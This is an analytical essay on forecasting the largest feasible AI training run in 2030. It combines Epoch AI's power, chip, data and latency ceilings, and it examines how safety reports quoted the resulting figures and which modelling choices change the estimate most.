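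A factor of 4 is possible for power, which would mean about 120 GW for AI in the United States instead of 30 GW. The country added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. At that pace, the extra 90 GW would take less than four years. Epoch thought suppliers could manage an expansion of about 100 GW with three to five years' notice, though it warned about slow grid connections and pipeline shortages.

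More power alone would not make a 2e29 run very likely. If electricity were unlimited and the chip and data ceilings stayed as published, the chance of such a run would rise from 32% to 64%. If data were unlimited too, the chance would be 81%, and chip supply would account for the remaining 19% chance of falling short. A 2e29 run is therefore very likely only if Epoch also underestimated the chip supply.

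Some of Epoch's assumptions are not cautious. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch noted that such models might run out of data at a run size ten times smaller, but set this aside because researchers understand their scaling poorly. A data ceiling ten times lower would cut the chance of a 2e29 run to about 19%. Epoch also suspected that its latency estimate was too optimistic, but this matters less because the latency ceiling is so high.

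Calling the ranges conservative is also in tension with calling them 80% intervals. If a range deliberately leans low, the true value will be above it more than one time in ten, so it isn't an 80% interval for what developers could achieve. It might still be one for supply if nobody makes an exceptional effort.

So if developers make a determined and well-funded attempt to raise several ceilings at once, it is reasonable to call a 2e29 run likely, but hard to justify calling it "very likely". This is a judgement about how far supplies would respond, which Epoch's simulation did not model.

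### How later reports passed the figure on

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for policymakers, assesses each bottleneck separately. Energy "likely will not prevent" growth at current rates until the end of the decade, depending on investment and policy. Chip production is "unlikely to prevent" it if investment continues, and there is "likely enough" data until 2030. The report then charts Epoch's four ceilings and describes training runs of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, as apparently feasible. The caption mentions many orders of magnitude of uncertainty but gives no probability that all four ceilings will be high enough.

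Some of the review's verdicts are stronger than its figures support. Its range for data is 1,000 to ten million times GPT-4, and the lower end is only a tenth of what the trend requires. For chips, it reports that a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's is possible, but this doesn't establish a tenfold safety margin over the trend. Such a run would be 2e30 FLOP, more than twice Epoch's chip median, and in the worked example chips allow it only 28% of the time. They allow the 2e29 run that the trend requires about 81% of the time.

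The review also warns that limits on moving data between chips could prevent runs 10,000 to ten million times larger than GPT-4's. The run it calls feasible is at the bottom of that range. It adds that new techniques or simple workarounds might permit much larger runs, but it doesn't lower its overall estimate to allow for the possibility that they won't.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Epoch's work to argue that computation could plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years. Like Epoch, it considers power, chips, data and latency one at a time, and it reports that none should stop the trend.

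DeepMind's researchers cite campuses of 1 to 5 GW as providing enough power and mention distributed training as a way to get more. Epoch's range for a single campus implies only about a one-in-six chance that one could support a 2e29 run. By Epoch's estimate, even a 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days for that run, which is longer than the nine-month upper end of its range for run length. The case for enough power therefore depends mainly on distributed training, which the paper treats as an addition.

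The paper makes the opposite error on chips. It pairs 100 million H100-equivalents available for one run with 2e29 FLOP, whereas Epoch paired them with 9e29. Epoch used the 100 million figure in two senses, which may have caused the confusion. At 40% of peak speed, 100 million H100s would finish 2e29 FLOP in about a month.

Epoch called data the most uncertain bottleneck, and its range implies about a one-in-five chance that there will be too little data for the headline run. The paper, however, attributes to Epoch the broad conclusion that data supply will not be a binding constraint.

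Each of these reassurances is about a different ceiling, so each can be right while the combined conclusion is wrong. If power, chips and data each have an independent 66% chance of being sufficient, "likely" is accurate for each, but the chance that all three are sufficient is only 29%.

To guarantee a 66% chance that all three inputs are sufficient without knowing how the shortages depend on one another, the three chances of a shortage must add up to no more than 34%. If that 34% is split equally, each input needs about an 89% chance of being sufficient. Showing that the run is unlikely requires only one input that will probably be too scarce.

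This problem weakens DeepMind's reasoning more than its conclusion. The conclusion requires only that continued growth be plausible, and a 32% chance, or any chance from 10% to 50%, is plausible enough to justify preparing for it. But a reader who took the four verdicts to mean that nothing will prevent continued growth would be overconfident.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the separate conclusions about energy and chips, including the comparison between 100,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4. It raises the expected power demand of the largest runs in 2030 from 1–5 GW to 4–16 GW, and says US expansion will probably support runs on the scale of 10 GW. The higher range comes from a demand forecast by Epoch AI, which did not model supply constraints in detail and warned that so much growth might not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

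The summary of the 2026 review also makes a joint claim, citing forecasts that the computation used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. The review gets roughly 3,000-fold growth when it extends the current trend of 5x a year. It puts the largest recent runs above 1e26 FLOP. Growing 125-fold from exactly 1e26 would lead to about 1.3e28 FLOP, which has a 90% chance of fitting under all four ceilings in the worked example, even if the ceilings are independent. If the largest runs already use 5e26 FLOP, the chance is about 63%. Growing 3,000-fold from 1e26 would lead to 3e29 FLOP, which has about a 23% chance of fitting.

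## Which choices in the calculation change the 2030 figure most?

The four ranges that Epoch AI published can yield a 2030 figure of 2.7e28 FLOP or 1.0e30, depending only on which summary of them a forecaster quotes. After that, the figure depends most on what the forecaster assumes about data, how many separate ceilings they count and how the ceilings are related. The exact shape of the curves matters much less. The comparisons below change one choice at a time, starting from independent ceilings and normal curves. (The results are again approximations from the fitted curves, not Epoch's figures.)

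### Which number to quote

| Summary | FLOP | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size feasible with 80% probability | 2.7e28 | How large a run can a developer plan with a one-in-five risk of falling short? |
| Geometric mean of the minimum | 9e28 | What is the average order of magnitude of the limit? |
| Median of the minimum | 1.0e29 | Which size has an even chance of being feasible? |
| Lowest median | 2e29 | Which size just fits under the central estimate of every ceiling? |
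| Arithmetic mean of the minimum | 2.5e29 | What is the average limit in FLOP? |
| Lowest mean | 1.0e30 | How high could the average limit be, if only the separate averages are known? |

The median is the best single guess if the penalty is proportional to the error in orders of magnitude. If the penalty grows with the square of that error, the geometric mean is best. The two are close here because the distribution of the minimum is only slightly skewed on a log scale.

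The arithmetic mean suits forecasts of anything that grows in proportion to FLOP. A company that charges a fixed price per FLOP earns as much from one run of 1e30 FLOP as from ten runs of 1e29, so the few scenarios with enormous runs should count heavily in its revenue forecast. Those scenarios should count for much less in a forecast of how capable the models will be, if each tenfold increase in computation brings a similar improvement.

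A developer signing contracts for power and chips may lose more by planning too large a run than by planning one that is too small. If each FLOP it plans for but can't use costs four times as much as each FLOP it could have used but didn't plan for, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the 20th percentile of the lowest ceiling, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. That is 2.7e28 FLOP, the size feasible with 80% probability. If the ceilings had perfect positive dependence, it would rise only to 4.4e28 FLOP. If training runs grow 4x a year, they will reach 2.7e28 FLOP about 17 months before they reach 2e29.

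The lowest median and the lowest mean are easy to calculate, but they treat each ceiling separately. The chance that a 2e29 run is feasible is 32% whichever one the forecaster quotes.

### How many ceilings to count

Suppose several independent ceilings each have the same median and the power ceiling's standard deviation of 0.78 orders of magnitude. The median of their minimum is 0.38 times the common median with two ceilings, 0.17 times with four, and 0.08 times with eight.

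Dividing a ceiling into parts can lower a forecast even when the forecaster has no new evidence. For example, a large new power supply may need a grid connection, gas turbines and transformers, and any of these can arrive late. Transformers alone can take up to two years, according to Epoch AI. If a forecaster replaces the power ceiling with three independent ceilings, each with the original range of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, the median of the lowest ceiling falls from 1.0e29 to 3.8e28 FLOP, and the chance that a 2e29 FLOP run is feasible falls from 32% to 8%.

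Reusing the original range for each part of the power supply is a mistake, because that range was for the supply as a whole and should already allow for late transformers. If three independent parts have equal chances of allowing a 2e29 FLOP run, each chance must be 79% to keep the overall chance at 50%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. Each part would then have a median of about 1.6e30 FLOP, eight times the median for power as a whole.

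Independence is doubtful here too, because a rush to build power stations would lengthen the wait for all three parts. With a correlation of 0.8 between the parts, reusing the range would cut the median for power to about half its original value, compared with to about a quarter if they were independent.

Some parts are also alternatives to each other. Companies have signed deals with power stations next to their data centres, partly to save on grid connection costs. If a developer can use either the grid or its own turbines, the limit is the higher of the two, not the lower. If two independent options each have the original power range, the median is about 5.3e29 when either is enough and about 7.5e28 when the developer needs both.

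Leaving out a real constraint causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Epoch's four ceilings don't include the developer's budget, for example, or the efficiency lost when chips wait for data. Adding a fifth independent ceiling with the same range as chips would lower the median from 1.0e29 to 8.5e28 and the chance of a 2e29 run from 32% to 26%.

People are bad at noticing such gaps. Psychologists studied this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to missing branches and that they judged a branch more important when it was split in two. When a branch is missing, its probability should move to the branch for all other causes, but *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that people transfer only part of it. The experiment suggested that people generally underrate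 causes that don't come readily to mind.

A reasonable rule is to give an input its own ceiling only if it can run short while the others are plentiful and there is separate evidence for the ceiling's range. Chips and power easily meet both conditions. Electrical transformers would meet them only if someone had estimated how large a training run the available transformers could support, and developers had no way around a shortage. A forecaster who splits an existing ceiling should recombine the parts and check that the result matches the range for the whole.

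### The data ceiling

The lower half of the data range affects the forecast more than the upper half, which has almost no effect. Keeping the median fixed and halving its distance to the 10th percentile, in orders of magnitude, raises the chance of a 2e29 FLOP run from 32% to 38%. Because FLOP grow as the square of tokens, this means raising the 10th percentile from 450 trillion effective tokens to about 1 quadrillion.

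Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 2e29 FLOP training run needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's central estimate for web text in 2030 is 750 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 1.7e29 FLOP. Epoch thought audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion, which would roughly close the gap. Images and video would add 40 trillion even at the bottom of Epoch's range for tokens per image.

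The answer for this run depends mainly on how much text survives quality filtering and whether other media add a modest amount. The top of Epoch's range depends on much bolder assumptions. In Epoch's illustration, the web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, the total doubles by 2030, and developers discard 80% and train on the rest ten times. Better evidence about those bolder assumptions would do little to improve the 2030 figure.

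Useful synthetic data might remove the data ceiling. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected that finding enough data could be hard but that synthetic data, images and other media should make the problem "surmountable". Without a data ceiling, the median of the minimum is 1.4e29 and the chance of a 2e29 run is 40%.

This ignores the power and chips needed to produce the synthetic data. If a developer uses synthetic data only when natural data run short, and producing it leaves half of the developer's power and chips for training, the median is about 1.2e29 and the chance is 37%.

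Worse data could lower the 2030 median more than better data could raise it. Sparse models might lower the data ceiling tenfold, which would cut the median to 5.0e28.

### Drawing a curve through three points

Three percentiles don't determine a distribution. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagines an expert who gives a median and quartiles that match a standard normal curve. A Cauchy curve, which looks similar in the middle but makes extreme values far more likely, passes through the same points. Also asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles helps little. When Gosling allows for small errors in the expert's judgements, such as stating a percentile 2.5 points too high or too low, practically any symmetric curve with one peak still fits.

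Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, survey families of curves that match three stated percentiles exactly. Some of these families let the analyst keep the percentiles and choose between normal, logistic and Cauchy versions. Logistic curves have somewhat heavier tails than normal ones. Applying each type to the logarithms of the four ceilings, with separate halves above and below the median, gives these results:

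| Type of curve | Size feasible with 90% probability (FLOP) | Median of the minimum (FLOP) | Chance that 2e29 is feasible | Chance that 1e31 is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3e28 | 1.0e29 | 32% | 0.01% |
| Logistic | 1.1e28 | 1.0e29 | 33% | 0.02% |
| Cauchy | 8e25 | 1.3e29 | 35% | 0.08% |

The choice of curve fitted to the published percentiles barely changes the median, which depends on parts of the curves close to those percentiles, but it changes the extremes a great deal. Gosling recommends showing experts what a fitted curve implies and letting them revise their judgements. That check rules out the Cauchy curve here, because the curve implies a 10% chance that no run above 8e25 FLOP will be feasible in 2030, and developers had already passed 1e26 by early 2026.

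The average of a single ceiling is fragile even with normal curves, and with logistic curves it can be infinite. This happens to the power ceiling because its upper tail shrinks so slowly, although the average of the minimum across ceilings stays finite.

Decision analysts often simplify further by replacing a curve with a few values. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* points out that this cuts off the tails. If the power ceiling could take only its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile values, a run above 2e30 FLOP would be impossible, whereas the fitted curves give it about a 1% chance.

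Ferson objects to any convenient curve that the evidence doesn't support. In one of his examples, an analyst knows only that the first of two numbers is between 0.2 and 0.3, while the second follows a lognormal curve with a median of 5. A simulation that treats every value from 0.2 to 0.3 as equally likely gives about a 15% chance that their product is below 1, but the chance is 50% if the first number is 0.2.

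The same objection applies to the ceilings. A run of 2e29 FLOP is between the 10th percentile and the median for both chips and data, so the published percentiles imply only that each has between a 50% and a 90% chance of allowing it. If the ceilings are independent and we assume nothing about the shape of their distributions, the chance that all four allow the run could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. The ends of that range require very odd forecasts. To reach 11%, a chip forecaster would have to put 40% of the probability between 1e29 and 2e29 FLOP and none between 2e29 and 9e29.

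Intervals that are too narrow are a more realistic worry. If Epoch's 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, but the medians are right, the median of the minimum falls to about 4.6e28 and the chance of a 2e29 run falls to 25%. This changes the 2030 figure far more than the choice between a normal and a logistic curve does.

*PERT Completion Times Revisited* lists wrong probability curves and merge bias as well-documented sources of error in project schedules. For the training ceilings, the curves matter less, because choosing between smooth ones moves the median by less than a third, while taking the minimum of the ceilings halves it.

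### Combining several forecasters

Epoch's forecasters published one set of ranges. If several groups had published their own, there would be two common ways to combine them. One is to average the probabilities that the forecasters give for each run size. The other is to average their percentiles, or quantiles, by averaging their 10th percentiles, then their medians, and so on.

Suppose one forecaster's median for the power ceiling is 5e28 FLOP and another's is 8e29, and each gives an 80% interval one order of magnitude wide. Averaging their percentiles on a log scale gives a single peak at 2e29 and an interval of 6e28 to 6e29, no wider than either forecaster's own. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks and an interval of about 2e28 to 1.7e30, nearly the range Epoch published. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast with two normal curves.

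Averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities both give a median of 2e29 FLOP for the power ceiling. But with the published ranges for chips and data, averaging percentiles gives a median of 1.3e29 FLOP for the lowest ceiling, while averaging probabilities gives 9e28. The training run size that is feasible with 80% probability differs by almost a factor of two, at 5.4e28 and 2.8e28 FLOP respectively.

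The evidence on which method works better is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles give the same mean, but that averaging percentiles always gives a narrower distribution. This second method also performed better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that averaging percentiles can help partly because averaged probabilities spread out as forecasters disagree more, which can make the combined forecast underconfident.

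*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports a much less favourable result for averaging percentiles, based on data from 49 studies of expert judgement. A statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged percentiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, but would reject equally weighted probabilities in only two.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two methods and treats the choice as an empirical question for each application. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* recommends taking the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each value instead of the average, and proves that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to combining percentiles.

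There is no record of past ceilings to test whether averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles works better. Averaging probabilities seems safer here because the estimates of power differ by a factor of 16, which is a sign of real uncertainty that averaging percentiles would hide.

The result also depends on whether we average the forecasters before or after calculating the joint chance. Suppose an optimist gives power, chips and data each a 90% chance of being sufficient, and a pessimist gives each 50%. Averaging the forecasters first gives 70% for each input, so the chance that all three are sufficient is 34%. Calculating the joint chance for each forecaster first gives 73% and 12.5%, which average to 43%. The second method accounts for the fact that someone pessimistic about power tends to be pessimistic about chips. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI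 Misuse* (2025) similarly draws every input in a trial from the same expert.

### Shared inputs and random draws

Drawing run length and the developer's share once per trial, instead of separately for power and chips, has little effect on the combined forecast. It gives the power and chip ceilings a correlation of about 0.16, which raises the median of the lowest ceiling by about 4% and the chance of a 2e29 FLOP run from 32% to 33%.

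The value chosen for a shared input, such as training duration, changes the 2030 figure more than how the simulation samples it. After its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and that developers would reach that limit around 2027 if training times kept growing by 1.4x a year.

If the largest run in 2030 lasts 8.6 months instead of the six months in the earlier power calculation, the power and chip ceilings both rise by a factor of 1.4. The median of the minimum rises to about 1.35e29, and the chance of a 2e29 run rises to 39%. If the published ranges are centred nearer four months than six, four being the log-scale midpoint of Epoch's two to nine, the median rises to about 1.8e29 and the chance to 47%.

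Random error in the simulation is tiny by comparison. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2% for the median and half a percentage point for the 32% chance. Ferson warns that no number of draws would show whether the assumptions about dependence are wrong.

### The choices in order

The table ranks the choices by how much they change the 2030 figure. In every row except the first, that figure is the median of the minimum.

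| Choice | 2030 figure (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest | Chance that 2e29 is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary to quote | 2.7e28 to 1.0e30 | 37 | 32% |
| Data ceiling ten times lower, or absent | 5.0e28 to 1.4e29 | 2.8 | 19% to 40% |
| Power split into three with the same range, or left whole | 3.8e28 to 1.0e29 | 2.7 | 8% to 32% |
| Dependence between the ceilings | 8e28 to 2e29 | 2.5 | 10% to 50% |
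| Averaging two forecasters' probabilities or percentiles | 9e28 to 1.3e29 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Straight lines or smooth curves | 9e28 to 1.3e29 | 1.4 | 29% to 35% |
| Shared inputs drawn separately or once | about 1.0e29 | 1.04 | 32% to 33% |

The top row has by far the largest factor because the summaries measure different things. The three that describe the centre of the minimum (its median and two means) differ by a factor of only 2.8.

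Most of these effects are small next to that of the uncertainty about power, whose 80% interval spans a factor of 100. If the power ceiling were known to be at the bottom of that interval, the median of the minimum would be 2e28. If it were known to be at the top, the median would be 3.7e29, 18 times higher. The median rises by less than a factor of 100 because chips and data start to limit the run when power is plentiful. Going from the bottom to the top of the 80% interval for data would raise the median only from 6e28 to 1.4e29, and doing the same for chips would raise it only from 1.0e29 to 1.3e29.

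Better evidence about power supply is therefore more useful than a better curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 4 to 16 GW, a much narrower range than Epoch's 2 to 45 GW, but that range is a forecast of demand, so it can't replace Epoch's range for supply.

Developers' own capacity is more relevant. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If a developer with 12 GW used 80% of it for one run, the run would have 9.6 GW, more than the 8 GW in Epoch's 2024 central estimate for the leading developer in 2030. The developer might not be able to divert that much power from serving users, or to link all its sites. But if the new figures justified doubling the whole power range, the median of the minimum would rise to 1.5e29 and the chance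 of a 2e29 run to 42%.

### What a forecast should report

A forecast of the largest feasible run should give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the lowest ceiling, and the chance that each of a few named run sizes is feasible, so that readers can use whichever summary suits their decision. The separate ceilings are still worth publishing because they show where better evidence would help, but readers can't combine them into a forecast without knowing how they are related.

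Epoch AI combined two uncertain quantities to estimate when training runs would stop getting longer. It drew random values for the growth in training time and for the longest worthwhile run, then calculated when training time would reach that limit in each draw. It published its code, the median date of May 2027, and a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

Scenarios are a poor substitute for a full distribution unless they come with probabilities. In a projection of how many large models developers will release, Epoch AI defined "conservative" and "aggressive" cases by changing three named inputs, which makes the assumptions easy to see. But low and high scenarios may not be equally likely. In the worked example, setting every training ceiling to its 10th percentile gives a limit of 2e28 FLOP, and setting every ceiling to its 90th gives 2e30. The true limit has a 15% chance of being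 below the first figure and only a 1% chance of being above the second.

The forecast should also state how the ceilings depend on one another. If the evidence can't narrow that dependence further, the forecast should give results for both independence and perfect positive dependence. It should list what each range assumes about funding, run length and synthetic data, and name the constraints it leaves out. Epoch AI did much of this in 2024, publishing its code, its inputs with their sources, and a table of correlations.

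## Which ceiling is most likely to bind first, and could anyone tell in 2030?

Power has the lowest median of the four ceilings, so it is tempting to call it the bottleneck. In the worked example with independent ceilings, power is lowest in about 59% of draws, chips in 21%, data in 20%, and latency in about one draw in 500. "Power binds first" is therefore a bet at odds of about three to two. (These shares, and the other results for the worked example below, are approximations from the fitted curves, not Epoch AI's figures.)

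### The probability of binding

Project planners call the equivalent number the criticality index. Richard Van Slyke proposed it in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (1963). To estimate it, a planner simulates the project many times and counts how often each activity is on the longest path.

For independent ceilings, the calculation takes each possible value of the power ceiling, finds the chance that every other ceiling is higher, and averages the results:

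P(power binds) = ∫ f(x) × P(chips > x) × P(data > x) × P(latency > x) dx

Here f(x) is the probability density of the power ceiling at x. If the power ceiling is at its 10th percentile, 2e28 FLOP, there is a 94% chance that the other three ceilings are all higher. That chance falls to 64% at the power ceiling's median and 13% at its 90th percentile. Averaged over the power ceiling's whole distribution, it is 59%, which is the probability that power binds first.

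This probability also measures how much a little more power would help. If the power ceiling rises by 1% in every scenario, the limit rises by 1% in the 59% of scenarios where power binds and stays the same in the rest. Its geometric mean therefore rises by about 0.59%.

Dependence changes this probability too. With the same four ranges, it rises from 59% to more than 99% under perfect positive dependence.

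### Power: what developers want and what they can get

Epoch AI, working with the American electricity research institute EPRI, projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. This is a forecast of demand and doesn't depend on how much electricity utilities can supply. It divides the growth in computation (4x to 5x a year) by improvements in chip efficiency (about 40% a year) and growth in run length (10% to 20% a year). At central values, power demand grows about 2.8x a year, or 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15).

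Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is closer to an estimate of supply. It describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The 4,800 km fibre network connecting them would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. With 2025 chips, the run would reach 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. With the chip efficiency, utilisation and six-month duration used earlier for 2030, 10 GW would yield about 3e29 FLOP.

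The study shows that a developer doesn't need 10 GW in one place, but not that 10 GW is available. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that these particular power stations could spare so much capacity. The study also cites an estimate that the US grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. That is much more than the 30 GW for AI in the 2024 central estimate, but it depends on utilities and developers agreeing to such terms.

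In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered 2019 to 2025, had put the doubling time for leading AI supercomputers at nine months. The newer trend rests on only ten record-holding observations, and when Epoch varied them to allow for errors in its data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Epoch describes the trend as what the industry is "willing and able to build", so it reflects both demand and supply.

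Power at the largest site has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more computation per watt. It doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1.04 GW for its computing hardware. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW in 2028, which is well within the 1 to 5 GW that the 2024 forecast gave for a single campus in 2030.

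The planned site with the most computing capacity is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. Running for six months at 40% of peak speed, it could complete about 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the headline run of 2e29 FLOP. A developer would need a much larger site by 2030, or several linked ones, to complete the headline run.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has documented why large sites are slow to get electricity. In its November 2026 outlook, it expects data centres' electricity consumption to double by 2030 and strain grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the total as 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 114 GW for all data centres worldwide. A data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as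 long.

O'Sullivan also reports that 93 large AI sites under construction will need around 50 GW. That averages about half a gigawatt each, so much of the new capacity will be at sites similar in size to the hypothetical ones in the 23-site study. But some of them may have to wait for power.

The IEA's forecast reflects supply limits as well as demand. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the agency's central outlook close to the previous year's, even though data centres' electricity demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, because equipment shortages hold back near-term growth. The shortages include memory and advanced packaging as well as gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. A forecaster who used the IEA's total as a power ceiling alongside a separate chip ceiling would therefore count chip shortages twice.

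On balance, this evidence supports raising the power range. AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, which is as much as the 2024 calculation allowed for AI in the United States alone in 2030. Epoch AI now considers more than 50 GW plausible for the United States by 2030. If the leading run still got 26% of the total, it would have 13 GW instead of 8 GW. Doubling the whole range would be generous, though, because Epoch based the 50 GW figure partly on trends in chip production and spending.

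### Chips: sales and shares

Chip sales can't exceed what customers want or what factories can make, so they equal the lower of the two. When factories are sold out, sales measure how many chips the factories can make.

That has been roughly the situation for two of the three main components. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating. AI chip designers can get more logic by taking capacity from phones and other products, but packaging and memory have almost no other customers to displace. AI chip output can therefore grow only as fast as suppliers add packaging and memory capacity or designers get more computing power from each unit. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and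 early 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A rough extrapolation shows how much depends on that growth rate. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5x, the total will reach about 860 million by the end of 2029. A developer that owned a fifth of them and used 80% of its share for one run would train on about 140 million, somewhat above Epoch's 2024 median of 100 million. If sales only double each year, the run would use about 67 million. Both figures fall well within the 2024 range of 20 million to 400 million, so two years of sales data have not ruled out much of it.

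The calculation also depends on the leading developer's share of the world's AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. With the AI laboratories at Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. Google owned about a quarter of all AI chips, but roughly half of its computing for machine learning went to its cloud business. The leading developer's share was therefore near the bottom of the 10% to 40% range that the 2024 forecast assumed for 2030, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining share.

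Developers also divide their chips among many uses. The power study found that AI's electricity use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. The 2024 ceilings assume that a developer could put 80% of its chips and power into one run. If it put in only a third, its largest run would be about 2.4 times smaller, even if the ceilings stayed the same.

### Data and latency

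There is less new evidence on data, and it is mixed. The hypothetical model in the 10 GW study is sparse, with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. A dense model following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need only about 410 trillion tokens for the same 5e28 FLOP. At the sparse model's ratio of 500 tokens per active parameter, a given stock of data would support a run with 1/25 as much compute as under the 20-token rule.

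That ratio comes from an illustration meant to test communication between sites, so it is weak evidence about how developers will train. Epoch AI also expected much of the computation in such a large run to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. These methods use less text from the web. The data ceiling may therefore be lower than the 2024 range for training on web text and barely relevant to these other methods, which makes the 20% chance that data bind the least reliable of the shares above.

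The latency ceiling now looks, if anything, higher than it did in 2024. Epoch's estimate that year assumed that the largest useful batch grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. The 10 GW study instead used 2025 research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that it grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Since parameters and data grow together under the 20-to-1 rule, this implies larger batches for very large models. Extrapolating the square-root relationship to 2,000 trillion tokens gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, compared with a maximum of 63 million for DeepSeek's V3 model.

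With batches that large, the run needs only about 1.8 million updates. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the required 4,800 km of fibre, or about 12 hours over the whole run. Sending the data takes longer, but at 6 petabits per second the exchanges between sites add at most five days to the 100-day run. These estimates rely on a long extrapolation in batch size, but latency binds so rarely in the worked example that even a sizeable error would hardly change the forecast.

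### What happens when one range changes

If new evidence raised the whole power range by a factor of 4.5, its median would rise from 2e29 to 9e29 FLOP, matching the chip median, but the median of the minimum would only double. A 9e29 FLOP run would need roughly 30 GW under the earlier assumptions, which is more than the evidence above supports.

| Power range multiplied by | Median of the minimum (FLOP) | Power lowest | Chips lowest | Data lowest | Chance that 2e29 is feasible |
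|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0e29 | 59% | 21% | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.5e29 | 47% | 27% | 25% | 42% |
| 4.5 | 2.1e29 | 34% | 36% | 29% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.7e29 | 23% | 43% | 33% | 58% |

(The ceilings are independent, and latency is lowest in about 1% of draws or fewer.)

The binding probabilities explain the size of the effect. At first, 59% of any proportional increase in power passes through to the geometric mean of the limit, but this share falls to 34% by the time power has risen 4.5-fold. The average over the whole increase is about 46%, so the geometric mean rises by a factor of 4.5^0.46, or 2.0.

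Bad news about power would matter more than good news. Dividing the power range by 4.5 would cut the median of the minimum by a factor of 2.9, to about 3.5e28, because power would then be the lowest ceiling in even more scenarios. Good news would matter less because chips and data would still limit the training run, and even unlimited power would leave the median at about 3.7e29.

### What the largest run of 2030 will show

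The size of the largest training run as of the end of 2030 may not be public. Epoch AI already has only limited data on the training of leading closed models released since early 2025, so outsiders may have to estimate the run's size from what they know about the developer's chips.

Even an exact figure for the largest run's compute would give only a lower limit for each ceiling. If someone completes a run of 2e29 FLOP, power, chips, data and latency all allowed at least that much. If the largest run is 3e28 FLOP, one of the four may have prevented a larger one, or no developer may have wanted to spend more on a single run, perhaps because experiments or paying users were a better use of the chips. A small run therefore can't show that the forecast was too high.

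A large run would be more informative. In the worked example, a run of 6e29 FLOP has a 10% chance of being feasible if the ceilings are independent and a 27% chance if they are perfectly positively dependent. Someone who gave those two views even odds before seeing such a run should afterward put about 73% on perfect dependence, provided developers were equally keen to attempt the run in both cases. But a run of that size would also suggest that Epoch's ranges were too conservative, and one observation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

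Suppose instead that developers did push until something stopped them, and that outsiders knew the limit but not the cause. The size of the limit would offer a clue:

| Size at which runs stopped (FLOP) | Power | Chips | Data | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 66% | 9% | 26% | under 1% |
| 2e29 | 57% | 25% | 18% | under 1% |
| 1e30 | 46% | 36% | 15% | 2% |

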